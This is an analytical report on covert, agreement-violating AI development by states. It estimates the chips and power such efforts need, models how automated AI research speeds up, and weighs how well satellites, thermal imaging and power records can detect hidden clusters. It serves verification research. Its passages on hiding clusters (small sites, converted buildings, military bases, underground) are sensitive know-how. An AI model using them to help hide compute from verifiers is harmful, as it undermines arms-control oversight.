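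The remaining stage is post-training, which turns a general text predictor into a capable agent. For OpenAI's first reasoning models, which work through problems at length before answering, Epoch AI assumed that this stage took between 1 and 30 percent of the compute used to train the original model. The range is wide because OpenAI hasn't published the figure. Epoch AI also notes that different training techniques turn compute into capability at different rates, so a stage that uses little compute could have large effects and still fall under a limit on total operations.

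Open-weight models are also fairly current. In 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models that can run on a single consumer graphics chip lagged the frontier by a year or less on several measures of performance. A covert effort can run much larger open models, so it would have started no further behind on those measures. The gap may have changed since, and benchmark scores do not show how well a model would do AI research.

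Stolen weights would close the gap entirely on the day of the theft. They wouldn't include the training data, the code or the record of failed experiments, which the thief would need to build a successor at the same pace. A stolen model can also be expensive to run, so the thief could use it to produce training data for a smaller model, a method known as distillation. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's claim that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose.

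Followers should in principle need fewer experiments than leaders, since they can copy what has already worked. MiniMax's high share for final runs fits this idea, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and MiniMax's falls to 12.2 percent excluding its video models. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive. Any such advantage would disappear once a covert effort caught up, because it would have no one left to copy.

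MiniMax also shows how cheaply a company could train models in 2025. It spent $141 million on research and development compute in the year to September 2025. The final runs of every model it released in 2025, apart from the video models, account for 12.2 percent of that, or $17 million. At $2 per chip-hour, in the middle of Denain and Wu's range, $17 million pays for about 1,000 H800s for a year.

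### The combined footprint

The three cases below each assume a year of work.

- **Low:** The effort starts from open weights and runs 30,000 agents on GB300s. It improves the model through reinforcement learning but never trains one from scratch. This training takes 10 percent of the compute of a base model that took 2 × 10^25 operations, within Epoch AI's range for GPT-4o, and achieves 10 percent of the chips' peak 16-bit rate. Experiments take 3.4 times as much hardware as training, the ratio at MiniMax with its video models included.
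- **Middle:** The effort runs 100,000 agents on GB300s and has a research program the size of Z.ai's, including final training runs of its own. Z.ai spent $216 million on research and development compute in a year. At $2 per chip-hour, this pays for 12,300 H100-class chips around the clock, and final runs take 12.3 percent of them.
- **High:** The effort runs a million agents on GB300s and trains a model on the scale of GPT-4.5. For that run, Epoch AI estimates 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, and the middle of those ranges equals about 21,000 chips for a year. Experiments take 9.4 times as much, the ratio at OpenAI in 2024.

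| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 1,300 H100e | 4,300 H100e | 43,000 H100e |
| Experiments | 2,200 H100e | 10,800 H100e | 198,000 H100e |
| Training | 640 H100e | 1,500 H100e | 21,000 H100e |
| Total | 4,100 H100e | 16,600 H100e | 262,000 H100e |
| IT power, depending on the chip | 3.5 to 9 MW | 14 to 35 MW | 220 to 550 MW |

Experiments and training make the footprint three to six times that of the agents alone. The high case may overstate the compute used for experiments. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's entire fleet, part of which served customers, grew from about 103,000 to 386,000 H100e during 2024. The company ratios also include any agents the companies ran for their own research, so the table may count some agents twice.

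Rental prices affect the estimates less than the age of the chips does. Experiments and training in the middle case need between 8,200 and 16,400 H100e across Denain and Wu's price range of $1.50 to $3 an hour. If the agents in the low case run on H200s, the total may rise from 4,100 to about 17,000 H100e.

The training figures are averages over the year, but an effort could concentrate its training in a shorter period. In the middle case, all 16,600 H100e could finish a year's final training runs in about a month if the agents and experiments stopped during that time. A verifier watching for a long training run would have only that month to notice it.

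## How large must a hidden effort be to matter strategically?

The smallest strategically significant effort could be a few thousand H100e or several hundred thousand, depending on what the state behind it wants. The state might want one dangerous capability, a lead over rivals that keep to the agreement, software progress that speeds itself up, or a head start in case the agreement collapses. A verifier who plans for only one of these aims may choose a size threshold that is far too high for another.

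### Four aims

A fixed capability is something an AI either can or can't do, such as breaking into well-defended military networks. The hardware needed to reach it depends on how far existing models are from it, and doesn't change with a rival's progress. If a published model nearly has the capability, more post-training may be enough, as in the low case of 4,100 H100e for a year. If reaching it requires a new model on the scale of GPT-4.5, the high case of 262,000 H100e is a better guide. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) suggests that AI could become superhuman in narrow fields such as cyber operations and mathematics long before it does so generally. A covert effort might therefore reach a militarily useful capability fairly early.

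Whether a hidden effort could overtake a rival depends on how strictly the agreement restrains that rival. Any hidden effort that kept making progress would eventually get ahead if lawful research stopped completely, but a small one could work for years and still fall further behind if lawful research only slowed.

Self-sustaining progress would mean that AI systems keep accelerating their own improvement without more researchers or chips. Supporters of an agreement worry most about this aim, because a hidden effort that achieved it could in theory outgrow its small beginnings.

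A head start matters only if the agreement fails. Both sides would then rush to build the strongest AI they could on all the chips they own, and a state that had continued its research in secret would start with better methods. The covert effort wouldn't need enough hardware to build the final system, because the state could use the chips it had declared under the agreement for that.

### Research labor and experiment compute

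Economists describe research with a production function, a formula for how much output each combination of inputs yields. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use this one for AI:

rate of improvement in algorithms = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms, K is experiment compute, and L is research labor by both people and agents. F combines K and L into a single amount of research effort, and θ is a constant. If φ is below 1, each percentage gain is harder to find than the last. λ is at most 1, and a lower value means researchers working in parallel duplicate more of each other's work.

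The form of F determines whether extra agents can make up for missing chips:

F(K, L) = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

γ is the weight of compute. σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If researchers' pay rises by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, a laboratory that minimizes its costs will use σ percent more compute per researcher. When σ is above 1, labor can stand in for experiments, for example by choosing and designing them better. When σ is below 1, research needs both, and whichever is scarce holds it back.

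Suppose compute and labor both start at 1 and have equal weight, so γ is one half. Agents then increase labor 100-fold while compute stays the same.

- **σ = 2:** F = (0.5 + 0.5 × 10)² = 30, so research effort rises 30-fold.
- **σ = 0.5:** F = 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 100) = 1.98, so research effort doesn't quite double. Even unlimited labor could only double it.

A covert effort can copy agents more easily than it can hide chips, so it would run short of compute before labor. Suppose it matches a leading company's research labor but has only 1 percent of the company's experiment compute. It would then produce 30 percent as much research effort as the company if σ is 2, but only 2 percent as much if σ is 0.5.

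Matching the labor may be harder than the formula suggests, because people still do some of the work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models better technology as both increasing the AI research done per unit of compute and shrinking the share of tasks that only humans can do. Only the second effect would reduce a covert effort's need for trusted staff. The model does not account for shortages of compute for experiments.

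### What the estimates show

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the behavior of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period, and the companies bought much more of it per employee. The size of this response implies that σ is 2.58, so labor and compute are good substitutes.

They then tried a version in which research depends on how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its best models. Those models grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive relative to pay, even as compute became cheaper. In this version, the estimate of σ is −0.10. Their equations don't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labor achieves nothing without more experiments.

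The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. Epoch AI's later estimate for OpenAI in 2024 is very different, with final training runs taking only about a tenth of research and development compute. Whitfill and Wu warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time. The first estimate is also uncertain, since it fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls their findings inconclusive.

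The second version counts experiments relative to the size of the model they are supposed to improve. By that measure, a small hidden effort working on small models would have plenty of experiments, and would run short only when it tried to improve a large one.

Whether software progress would speed up if AI did all the research depends on the returns to research effort, r, which equals λ ÷ (1−φ) in the formula above. If r is above 1, progress speeds up because growth in the research workforce more than offsets the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, estimated r at between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If r stayed that high and nothing else slowed research, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation.

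Researchers at Forethought, a research organization, reach similar conclusions. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that AI progress could plausibly keep accelerating even with a fixed amount of hardware. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden think there is about a 60 percent chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress.

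Cunningham and colleagues conclude that today's AI probably hasn't reached that point. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In their model, progress sustains its own acceleration if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported followed a 16-point improvement, or 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think 9 percent is very likely an overestimate, but they also think the gain per point has been rising.

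These findings are compatible, because AI could be too weak to accelerate its own progress now but strong enough once it can do all the research. However, the estimates of r don't account for a shortage of experiment compute, which a covert effort would have. Cunningham and colleagues also describe an economic cycle in which better AI brings in revenue that pays for more chips. A covert effort can't sell its products openly, so it would have to rely on software progress alone, while lawful companies would benefit from both software progress and more chips.

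### From pace to size

If an effort has a hundredth of a leader's agents and a hundredth of its experiment compute, F is also a hundredth as large, whatever the value of σ. The pace of progress then depends on λ:

pace relative to the leader = (share of the leader's research hardware)^λ

Nobody knows λ for AI research, so the examples below use 0.5 and 1. They assume agents good enough that the number of human researchers no longer matters, and they count only progress in algorithms. In each example, the leader uses roughly 800,000 H100e for research, as Anthropic may have done at the end of 2025.

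If the agreement slows lawful research to a tenth of its former pace, a hidden effort that starts level with the leader gets ahead with more than 8,000 H100e when λ is 0.5, or more than 80,000 when λ is 1. If lawful research continues at a quarter of its former pace, the thresholds rise to 50,000 and 200,000.

Starting behind raises the hardware requirements much more. To catch up in three years, an effort that starts one year of normal progress behind has to advance at 43 percent of the old pace while its rival advances at 10 percent. This takes about 150,000 H100e with λ at 0.5 and 350,000 with λ at 1. A state that relies on published models would need far more hidden hardware than one that already has a leading model when the agreement starts.

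A smaller effort could still give a state a head start. A covert effort using 8,000 H100e for five years would do as much research as the leader used to do in six months if λ is 0.5, or in 18 days if λ is 1. A six-month lead could be decisive if AI progress were very fast when the agreement collapsed, but an 18-day lead probably wouldn't be. The state might also lose some of its lead when it moved to its full stock of chips, because the methods that work best in small experiments may not work best in large ones.

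The formula gives no minimum size for self-sustaining progress. Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is above 1, acceleration requires φ + λ to be greater than 1, regardless of the amount of hardware. If that condition holds, a small effort can also accelerate, but it takes longer because it has less hardware. If σ is below 1, acceleration requires φ to be above 1, which they consider fairly implausible because a fixed number of human researchers could then have set off an explosion without any AI. With σ below 1, an effort of any size would therefore probably need to add chips for its progress to accelerate.

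### 500,000 against 200 million

The most detailed public argument that a covert effort would be slow comes from *Plan A*, a scenario released in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race and to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. In one branch, a covert project has about 500,000 H100e. The scenario's world has about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, four to five times the estimated stock of late 2026, and about half of them are used for AI research and development.

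The covert project therefore has 0.25% of the world's AI computing power, or 0.5% of the computing power used for AI research. The group expects such a small effort to move slowly because it regards compute as a key driver of progress. It also expects the covert project to learn some methods from lawful research, all of which is public in the scenario. To limit this, the plan holds back new algorithms and lets lawful AI improve mainly through more chips, which a covert project can't copy.

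A defender of the Plan A scenario gave the group's estimates in a comment under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. Even with a competent operation to divert chips beforehand, a covert project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading laboratories had before the deal. It would have around a 10 percent chance of reaching "TED-AI" undetected before 2040. TED-AI is the group's term for an AI that at least matches top human experts at nearly all mental work. The 10 percent reflects both slow progress and the risk of discovery, so it doesn't show how likely the project would be to succeed if nobody were looking for it.

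*Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, gives a similar forecast for a larger effort. Alexander writes that if China hid 1.5 percent of its compute from the verifiers, an intelligence explosion would take more than a decade. The formula above gives a similar answer. If a leading company would take a year and a half after full automation to increase its pace tenfold, an effort with a thirtieth of the hardware would take about 8 years with λ at 0.5 and 45 years with λ at 1.

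The comparison with 200 million H100e is convincing if the agreement lets lawful companies keep improving their AI. *Plan A* permits a great deal of monitored research, and a project with half a million H100e is very unlikely to overtake companies that use a hundred million for this work. But if an agreement banned automated AI research, lawful companies would use their chips to serve customers instead. The covert project would then have few competitors, and its share of the world's chips would be a poor guide to its chances.

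A hidden effort's share of the world's chips matters even less if its goal is a fixed capability. Half a million H100e is almost twice the high case and more than OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2024. Over ten years, it would supply as many chip-hours as Anthropic's late-2025 research hardware would supply in more than six years. If that is enough to produce an AI that can disable a rival's defenses, the chips in other countries don't make the task harder.

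But they could make the result less useful by running AI that strengthened those defenses. Chan and colleagues note that in cyber operations, attack and defense can both move at the speed of AI. In biology, by contrast, a virus spreads by itself, but people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to patients one at a time. A rival with vastly more compute could therefore cancel out some capabilities but not others.

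The group's forecasts suggest that a head start deserves as much attention as a finished system. The group puts the chance that the deal dissolves or badly degrades before 2040 at about 50 percent, five times the chance that a covert project reaches TED-AI undetected. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* also mentions Tom Davidson's worry that the plan would build up "dry tinder", a large stock of chips that states could suddenly turn to AI research. The more declared chips a state has when the agreement fails, the more it could gain from methods it had developed in secret.

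### A few thousand chips and a better algorithm

Some critics of the plan think hardware is the wrong thing to watch. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement of the scenario, one reader cited the researcher Steven Byrnes and argued that someone might discover a learning algorithm efficient enough to make AI superhuman on modest hardware. The reader didn't say how many chips that would take, but a few thousand would be modest compared with the world's stock.

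The human brain is the best evidence for this view. A common but very uncertain estimate is that it performs the equivalent of about 10^15 operations a second, half the peak 8-bit rate of one H100. It also learns from far less text than a language model does. If a machine could learn as efficiently, a thousand chips could run roughly a thousand experts, or more.

Nobody knows how to build such a machine. The scenario's defenders argue that people have long searched for brain-like designs without success, and that large jumps in efficiency at small scale have been rare. One of them would worry more if there were reason to expect a much larger search effort. A covert population of 100,000 agents could be such a reason, although the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did badly at open-ended research, which finding a new kind of algorithm would require.

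Evidence also suggests that better algorithms help small efforts less than large ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite a finding by Gundlach and others that algorithmic progress made training about 1.5 times as efficient each year at small scale and 2.5 times at the scale of leading models. Over five years, these rates compound to about 8-fold and 98-fold. Cunningham and colleagues also give an extreme case in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms do not increase capability until the developer gets more compute.

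Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in this evidence. Companies that expected to have more compute every year had little reason to look for algorithms that work best when compute doesn't grow, but a hidden effort with a fixed number of chips would have good reason to look for them. Past progress at small scale may therefore underestimate what such an effort could find, though this is not evidence that a thousandfold improvement is available.

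Many of the quicker gains are also limited. Cunningham and colleagues note that if a kernel already runs at half the speed the chip allows, its speed can at most double. A small effort might improve rapidly for a few months through such gains and then slow down.

A small covert effort probably could not build superhuman AI in the next few years. It could more plausibly develop a narrow capability or gain a head start, neither of which needs a breakthrough. If someone did find a far more efficient algorithm, no agreement based on counting chips could hold for long. Astral Codex Ten similarly argues that once academic-grade hardware is enough to train a dangerous AI, anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers.

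### Proposed sizes

The table includes sizes that their proposers consider dangerous and others they consider too small to be a great danger. Entries without a named proposer come from the worked examples.

| Size of the effort | Who proposes it | Meaning of "matter" | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Modest hardware", no number given | A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement | Fixed capability | Superhuman AI, if someone finds a much better algorithm |
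| Thousands of chips for several months | Baker and colleagues | Fixed capability | Large-scale AI development |
| 4,100 to 262,000 H100e for a year | Low and high cases | Fixed capability | Anything from an improved open model to a new one on the scale of GPT-4.5 |
| 8,000 H100e for five years | Worked example | Head start | 18 days to six months of a leader's research |
| 8,000 to 200,000 H100e | Worked example | Overtaking a rival | A growing lead, from a level start |
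| 150,000 to 350,000 H100e | Worked example | Overtaking a rival | Drawing level in three years, from a year behind |
| About 500,000 H100e | AI Futures Project | Fixed capability | Slow progress towards expert-level AI |
| 1.5 percent of compute, or 3 million H100e if applied to a world stock of 200 million | Astral Codex Ten | Self-sustaining progress | An intelligence explosion after more than a decade |
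| No minimum | Whitfill and Wu | Self-sustaining progress | Acceleration at any size if labor can replace experiments, with fewer chips taking longer |

With 2026 chips, 500,000 H100e would draw between 425 and 1,050 megawatts of IT power, as much as some of the world's largest data centers. An effort of 8,000 H100e would draw 7 to 17 megawatts, far below the roughly 100 megawatts at which Epoch AI's public tracker generally begins.

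## Can satellites find a cluster of that size?

Satellites would probably reveal a new site with several hundred thousand H100e, but they are much less likely to reveal a cluster of 8,000. Commercial satellites could photograph the smaller cluster's building in fine detail, but it could look like thousands of others, giving an analyst no reason to pick it out.

### From chips to buildings

Satellites can't count chips, so analysts look for the power, cooling and space that chips need. Older Nvidia chips draw about 1.3 kilowatts of IT power per H100e, so 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts. The 1.3-kilowatt figure is between the 1.5 in Epoch AI's worked example and the 1.2 implied by Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, which estimates that a mix of H100s, H200s and newer B200s supplies 276,000 H100e on 340 megawatts. For newer chips, the table below uses Colossus 2's 0.85 kilowatts per H100e.

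Across the 99 sites on Epoch AI's map, total capacity including cooling is about 1.3 times IT power, and the table uses the same ratio. Nearly all the electricity leaves as heat. The table also uses typical equipment sizes, with a large air-cooled chiller removing 1.5 megawatts of heat and a large diesel generator supplying 2.5 megawatts. The cooling towers are like those at Google's Omaha site, which remove about 30 megawatts each. The footprint is based on the plan for a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that the plan puts 100 megawatts on 100,000 square meters.

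| | 100 H100e | 1,000 H100e | 10,000 H100e | 100,000 H100e | 1 million H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT power, newer chips | 85 kW | 0.85 MW | 8.5 MW | 85 MW | 850 MW |
| IT power, older chips | 130 kW | 1.3 MW | 13 MW | 130 MW | 1,300 MW |
| Heat leaving the site | 110 to 170 kW | 1.1 to 1.7 MW | 11 to 17 MW | 110 to 170 MW | 1,100 to 1,700 MW |
| Cooling equipment | A few rooftop air conditioners | 1 or 2 chillers | 7 to 11 chillers | 70 to 110 chillers, or 4 to 6 towers | 700 to 1,100 chillers, or 37 to 57 towers |
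| Footprint | 85 to 130 m² | 850 to 1,300 m² | 8,500 to 13,000 m² | 85,000 to 130,000 m² | 0.85 to 1.3 km² |
| Substation | None | Usually none | One small one | 1 or 2 of 150 MW | 8 to 12 of 150 MW, or fewer larger ones |
| Backup generators | 1 small one | 1 | 5 to 7 | 45 to 70 | 440 to 680 |
| Construction | Delivery of a few racks | Fitting out a room | Fitting out a building | A new building or a large conversion | A few thousand workers for about two years |

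The low case of 4,100 H100e would need three to five chillers, two or three generators and about as much space as a large supermarket. The high case of 262,000 H100e would need at least ten large cooling towers and two or three big substations.

The table's last entry for construction comes from Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, which describes OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. That site needs more land than 450 soccer fields (about three square kilometers), so a data center's whole plot can be much larger than the footprint in the table. Small clusters can take up less space than the table suggests, since six modern racks hold 1,000 H100e.

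The computing power in a building of a given size is also rising quickly. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the site's first building opened in 2024 with 40,000 H100e on 79 megawatts. It projects that a fifth building will add about 400,000 H100e in 2028 on the same power. The two buildings might look much alike from above.

### Counting fans

Optical satellites photograph the ground in sunlight. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how analysts can get from such a photograph to an estimate of power:

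1. They start with a lead, such as a news story or a permit. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's staff searched images of the county, found newly cleared land, and matched the buildings there to an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana.
2. They look for three features around a large building: cooling units with fans on top, a row of backup generators, and a substation. Warehouses and factories may have one of these, but rarely all three.
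3. They date the construction with free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites. Each pixel covers ten meters, which is enough to show cleared land and new roofs.
4. They buy an image with pixels of 30 centimeters or less, identify the type of cooling, and count the units and their fans.
5. They estimate what each unit can remove from its type, its floor space and the number and diameter of its fans, using a model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products.

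A formula then gives the power of the computers:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting.

One of Google's buildings in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and the model gives them a total capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit lists a flow of 144,480 gallons of water a minute, which converts to 212 megawatts by the industry's usual rule. Both figures are for the heat the towers could remove, and the computers may produce much less. Epoch AI itself estimates 79 megawatts of IT power for each building at the site. Spare towers, or fans that run below full speed, could explain the gap.

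The model's results were between 77 and 118 percent of the other estimates Epoch AI had for comparison, such as those based on the number of chips. However, Epoch AI had adjusted the model using the same reference data, so these results are a weak guide to its accuracy at unfamiliar sites. Misidentifying the type of cooling can cause much larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which they recognized as impossible for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space.

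For well-known sites, other evidence can correct such errors. Epoch AI has six sources for the power of each building at Abilene, with figures ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts. At a hidden site, an analyst might have only the image, and would also have to guess which chips were inside. Epoch AI usually infers the chip type from the owner's known purchases.

### Ajman and Colossus

The Federation of American Scientists, a research group with long experience analyzing images of nuclear sites, compared satellite images of two data centers with what companies had announced.

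The developer Khazna announced on October 15, 2024 that work had begun at Ajman. An image from the day before supports this, showing the outline of the site and disturbed soil. The following April, Khazna said the steel structures were complete, but an image taken 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations and large areas of bare ground. The steel frame doesn't seem to have been close to completion until August, though Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". The company had also promised operation by the third quarter of 2025, then moved completion of the first phase to December 2026, which fits the images much better.

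The most useful image of Ajman for a verifier looking for hidden sites dates from May 2024, five months before the announcement. It shows vehicles, storage units and two fenced construction yards, but nothing that points to a data center. Cooling equipment and substations usually come near the end of construction, after the foundations, frame, roof and walls, so a hidden data center can look like any other large building for most of its construction.

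This shortens the warning a verifier gets. At Omaha, Epoch AI saw cooling towers at the second building about four months before it judged the building to be operating, and at the third building about eight months before. To stop an effort before it started, a verifier would have to buy the right image, recognize the equipment and persuade others within that time.

Colossus 1, in Memphis, was already operating when the Federation of American Scientists studied it in satellite images, which show three substations. The local utility had published the capacity of two of them, 8 and 150 megawatts. The third looked about as large as the 150-megawatt one, so it probably supplied another 150. The utility later confirmed that it was building a substation to supply that amount. An estimate based on the cooling equipment ranged from 200 to 500 megawatts, and the published figure was 300.

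Aerial photographs also exposed a breach of the site's permits. The owner, then called xAI, had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs taken from a chartered plane in April 2025 showed 35. After complaints, the company began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12. The case is encouraging for arms control because the turbines stood outdoors and observers could compare their count with a published limit. The chips were inside and could not be seen, so their number had to come from other sources.

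### Heat

The chips in a data center turn almost all their electricity into heat, and the light that carries data out through fiber cables takes away a negligible amount of energy. A cluster drawing 10 megawatts must therefore get rid of about 10 megawatts of heat for as long as it runs.

Thermal infrared sensors measure the radiation that warm surfaces emit, so they also work at night, when sunlight isn't heating the surrounding roofs. *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026), by the British company SatVu, describes images in which each pixel covers 3.5 meters and each scene covers 16 square kilometers. SatVu launched its second thermal satellite in March 2026.

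An object smaller than a pixel changes the reading only in part:

contrast in the pixel ≈ share of the pixel the object fills × difference in temperature

Suppose a chiller is 12 meters long, 2.4 meters wide and 10 degrees Celsius warmer than the roof around it. It can fill about 69 percent of a 3.5-meter pixel, which raises the reading by up to 7 degrees. The free thermal images from NASA's Landsat satellites have pixels of about 100 meters. The same chiller would fill 0.3 percent of one of those pixels and raise the reading by 0.03 degrees, far too little to notice.

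A good thermal sensor could pick up the cooling for about 1,000 H100e, but so many ordinary buildings have chillers that detecting one would be little evidence of a cluster. Surface temperature is also a poor measure of total heat. Chillers release most of their heat into moving air, and cooling towers release it by evaporating water, so a tower can remove 30 megawatts of heat while its outer surfaces are only slightly warm.

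Repeated images help more than single ones because they can show whether a building stays warm at night. Offices and shops cool down then, whereas research agents can work around the clock. *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that a planned group of SatVu satellites could revisit a place up to 20 times a day. Thick cloud blocks thermal infrared as well as visible light, which would cause long gaps in some regions, though a few missed days matter little when a cluster runs for a year.

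In the image Lagonsin describes, SatVu could tell the active parts of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, from the idle ones. But verifiers would have trouble telling such a mine from an AI data center, because bitcoin machines run day and night and their heat looks the same from orbit as the heat of AI chips.

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, call infrared imaging particularly promising because the heat of so many chips is difficult to mask, but the Federation of American Scientists lists thermal imaging of data centers as a subject for future research. Physics supports Wasil and colleagues' view for large sites, but it is largely unproven whether the method can reliably find unknown ones.

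### Three different tasks

Satellites are good at monitoring a site analysts already know about. Epoch AI used seven detailed images of Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, to follow construction and judge when each building started operating. It treated colored smears from spinning fans, water vapor above the cooling towers, and cars parked outside as signs of operation. The smears appear because satellite cameras record different colors at slightly different moments. One building was structurally complete in February 2025 except for several cooling towers, but Epoch AI didn't consider it operational until May 2026.

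Recognizing a data center among a few suspicious buildings is harder, though often possible. Images can sometimes even distinguish AI data centers from ordinary ones. The North Zone at Horinger, for example, lacks the cooling that AI work requires. But the Federation of American Scientists warns that designs vary widely between companies and countries. In hot, dry places such as the United Arab Emirates, the substation may be indoors, and a substation beside a large building may serve a neighbor instead.

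Searching a whole country without leads is by far the hardest task. The Federation of American Scientists considers optical images poorly suited to it, because even very large data centers may look too generic to spot unless analysts already know where they are. Wasil and colleagues are more hopeful that machine learning could do much of the searching, as it has begun to do for nuclear monitoring, but the Federation calls automated detection of data centers currently "primarily conceptual."

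China's size alone makes a search difficult. The country covers about 9.6 million square kilometers, or 600,000 of SatVu's scenes. Photographing all of it once would cost about $144 million at $15 per square kilometer, the low end of the prices the Federation of American Scientists gives for commercial optical images. A major government can afford that and has its own satellites, but the price rises steeply for images sharp enough for analysts to count fans. A government could save money by skipping deserts and mountains, but it might miss a site there.

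Epoch AI's map is the best public evidence of how much an organized search can find. It covered an estimated 15 percent of the world's AI computing power in November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, and 44 percent by September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. By December the estimate was 46 percent, with a 90 percent chance that the true share was between 30 and 79 percent.

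Epoch AI concentrates on the largest sites and mainly on the United States, so the missing half doesn't measure what satellites would fail to find. It does show how much a search depends on cooperation. Epoch AI finds sites through news, company announcements, social media and other databases as well as images, and most of the owners aren't hiding them. But it cautions that some data centers will be too obscure to appear in any of these sources, and that the many sites under 100 megawatts could add up to a significant share of AI computing power. The low and middle cases are both well below 100 megawatts.

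### False alarms

Suppose a country has a million large commercial and industrial buildings, and ten of them contain hidden clusters. A program checks images of all of them and flags 90 percent of the hidden clusters and only 1 percent of the other buildings. These numbers are invented, and the program would be very good by current standards.

share of alarms that are real = (hidden sites × detection rate) ÷ (hidden sites × detection rate + other buildings × false-alarm rate)

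The program finds nine of the ten hidden clusters, but it also flags about 10,000 buildings that don't contain one. Only about one in 1,100 flagged buildings contains a cluster. For half the flagged buildings to contain one, the program could wrongly flag no more than nine buildings in a million.

A second test would shorten the list. If night-time thermal images ruled out 95 percent of the false alarms and kept 90 percent of the hidden clusters, about 500 other buildings and eight hidden clusters would remain. It would be feasible to investigate that many, for example by checking their electricity records. But this calculation assumes that the two tests' errors are unrelated. Cold stores, bitcoin mines and ordinary data centers have both heavy cooling and steady heat, so both tests would flag many of them.

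False alarms are a much smaller problem when the verifier looks only for large sites, because few other buildings resemble them. Perhaps 2,000 buildings in the same country have enough cooling and electrical equipment for 100 megawatts. A false-alarm rate of 1 percent would then produce 20 false alarms, and analysts could study each one in detail. Large clusters are also easier to see in satellite images.

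The smallest cluster that satellites alone could find therefore probably draws between 50 and 100 megawatts, or about 40,000 to 120,000 H100e with Nvidia chips. The Federation of American Scientists begins to call data centers hyperscale in the same power range. This estimate is a judgment, not a measured detection rate, and it applies to a new, above-ground site whose operator hasn't split the hardware across sites.

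### Existing buildings and restricted sites

Satellites can see fewer signs of a cluster in a converted building, because no one has to clear land or lay foundations. The research firm Cleanview reports that one of the buildings at Colossus 2 is a former logistics warehouse of about 75,000 square meters, and that Colossus 1 started up four months after its first mobile generators arrived. Even a very large cluster can therefore appear between a verifier's yearly reviews of a region. New cooling and power equipment would still be visible outside a conversion that large, but perhaps not outside one with a few thousand H100e.

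Heavy electrical equipment and waste heat are normal at an industrial site. A 10-megawatt cluster inside a plant that already uses 300 megawatts would add about 3 percent to the plant's power use, and the plant's heat output might vary by more than that from week to week. Wasil and colleagues say an important limit on remote monitoring is that a cluster could be disguised as another energy-intensive facility. This disguise would be much less useful for a 500-megawatt cluster, since few industrial sites use that much power.

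Military bases have a different advantage for a state that wants to cheat, because fences, guards, backup power and windowless buildings attract little attention there and outsiders can't easily visit to investigate. Analysts can still notice a large new cooling plant, but they may have no way to learn what it cools.

Building underground hides the computers, but workers must still remove soil or rock, and the site must still release the computers' heat. Wasil and colleagues point out that researchers have used commercial images to detect new tunneling at Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. Those researchers already knew where to look. In a national search, mines, railways and other tunnels would add to the false alarms.

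## Would electricity use give a hidden cluster away?

A cluster hidden in an ordinary building or under a mountain still needs electricity. A utility with meters on its local lines could probably notice a new load of 1 megawatt, which is enough to run and cool 600 to 900 H100e. A foreign government that sees only regional or national totals would probably miss 20 megawatts and might miss 200.

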